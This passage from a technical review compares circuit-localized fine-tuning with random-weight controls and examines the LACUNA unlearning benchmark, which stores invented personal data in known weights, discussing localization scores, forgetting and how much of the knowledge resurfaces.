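|---|---|---|---|---|
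| None | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| Circuit heads | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| Heads with the most negative scores | 53.2 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 69.2 |
| Heads with scores near zero | 50.5 | 65.5 | 39.4 | 58.7 |
| All parameters | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

These numbers can be split as described at the start, except that the methods are roughly equal in accuracy on the new languages rather than in forgetting. On the emotion test, training the circuit preserved 34.1 points more than training everything. Training random heads preserved 30.0 of those points, and the choice of heads added the other 4.1. On the topic test, random heads preserved 52.1 points and the choice of heads added 5.0. So roughly nine-tenths of the protection on these two tests came from training fewer weights. On Indonesian sentiment, the skill the circuit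 was found for, random heads did slightly better than the circuit.

The share of the benefit credited to restriction may be exaggerated. All the methods used the same learning rate, and full fine-tuning seems to have badly damaged the model. Its perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14 to 136. A lower rate would have reduced the benefit of restriction, and the choice of heads would have accounted for a larger share. The topic scores are also a poor measure of retention, because they rose well above the original model's. Training on sentiment presumably taught the model something useful for other classification tasks, perhaps the answer format.

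In the three-billion-parameter Llama, the circuit scored 3.3 points higher than random heads on emotion but 1.8 points lower on topic. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the controls outside the circuit scored slightly higher on average than the circuit in Qwen2.5-0.5B, on both the new languages and English.

Nur'aini and colleagues accept that the circuit doesn't perform best on every measure, but argue that it is still the better choice because ablation shows that the original skill depends on it. That result is much weaker evidence about the edit. If heads that play almost no part in the original skill can learn the new languages just as well, the circuit can't be the reason the training worked.

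### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

Checking one localization method against another is circular. Boglioni and colleagues avoid this in LACUNA, released in July 2026, by choosing where the knowledge will be stored before the model learns it.

The experiment used 1,200 invented people with details such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, divided into six groups. Each group was assigned a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. During continued pretraining of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups became the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the knowledge to be removed was in a known 15% of the eligible weights.

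The main score is an AUROC that measures how well the changes to the weights distinguish that 15% from the rest. A score of 0.5 means the method changed both groups alike. Boglioni and colleagues measured the changes in several ways and used each method's best result.

They tested SimNPO, which can update any weight, and two methods that pick components first. AlphaEdit edits early and middle MLP layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to pick modules where the forget and retain sets pull in different directions. They also built an oracle, which was told the right weights and trained only those, with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The results below are for e-mail addresses in the smaller model. The last two columns show how much of the correct answers the model still reproduced:

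| Method | Localization score | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

The oracle's high localization score follows from its design, since it could not change any other weights. Its forgetting is more interesting, because it removed more of the targeted information than SimNPO despite using a cruder loss. In the larger model, forgetting the e-mail addresses also lowered the MMLU score by only 1.5 points with the oracle, compared with 28.8 with SimNPO.

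Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the forgotten details would return after further training on other people's data. In the main test, on e-mail addresses, many returned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO, and the fewest with the oracle. But SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant for phone numbers and driving-licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

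This does not prove that changing the right weights makes unlearning last, because the oracle also differs from the other methods in its loss and in how many weights it may change. Boglioni and colleagues did not run the oracle's loss on a random 15% of the weights, the one comparison that would isolate the effect of location. SimNPO's result is also evidence against that claim, since the method suppressed most of the forget set while barely favouring the weights that held it.

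LACUNA provides even less evidence about circuits, because it tested no circuit-discovery methods. Such methods would be at a disadvantage, because the chosen weights are scattered at random through the model's matrices and every head and MLP layer contains about the same share of them. A method that selects whole components can't do better than chance unless it also picks out the right weights inside them. AlphaEdit and MemFlex face the same problem, although their scores did not improve when Boglioni and colleagues considered only the components each method had edited. In a naturally trained model, knowledge may be much more concentrated, or may depend on components that work together.

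SimNPO's score is still a reason for caution about methods that rank weights by their gradients. SimNPO follows the gradient of a forget loss and could change every weight, yet its changes hardly favoured the weights where training had stored the information. A gradient measures how much a weight currently affects the answer, and many weights can affect the answer without storing the information. However, optimisers often even out the size of updates, which could partly hide how much the gradient favoured the weights that do store it.

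### Why the findings differ

Das and Roy saw the largest advantage over random choices with few modules, while Chen and colleagues saw an advantage only when they trained most of the model. The length of the update may explain the contradiction. LOCUS makes much of its update in a single change to the existing matrices, followed by 100 small steps. That single change resembles the activation swaps used to choose the modules, so the scores should still apply. Chen and colleagues trained for ten epochs, which gave other components time to take over. If this is right, a circuit should be a better guide for MANSU, which takes at most 30 steps, than for CLUE, which trains for six epochs. This explanation is still a guess, because none of these studies varied the length of training with a random control at each length.

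The kind of knowledge probably matters too, though the evidence is weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest. LOCUS did well on hazardous knowledge, and Chen and colleagues' circuits had a slightly larger lead on biology than on induction. Sentiment is closer to a skill, and the sentiment circuit's heads learned the new languages hardly better than random heads did. But the same heads protected emotion recognition by three or four points more than random heads did. An account based only on circuits moving would not predict this.

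How much location matters also depends on what the experiment measures. A method can easily pass a test of ordinary forgetting even if it changes the wrong components. Location should matter more when someone tries to reach the knowledge another way, as Guo and colleagues' results with reworded questions suggest. LOCUS slowed the return of hazardous knowledge under further training, and LACUNA's oracle resisted resurfacing best in the main test. Neither result has a random control, and Chen and colleagues' experiments, which do, don't test whether the knowledge comes back.

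A variant of LACUNA could close that gap. In early trials, Boglioni and colleagues assigned whole attention heads and MLP neurons to each group instead of scattered weights, and the models memorised the data about as well. A circuit-discovery method would have a fair chance of finding knowledge stored that way. Researchers could then apply the same loss to the circuit, the true location and several random sets of the same size, stop each run at the same level of forgetting, and compare the damage and what knowledge resurfaces.
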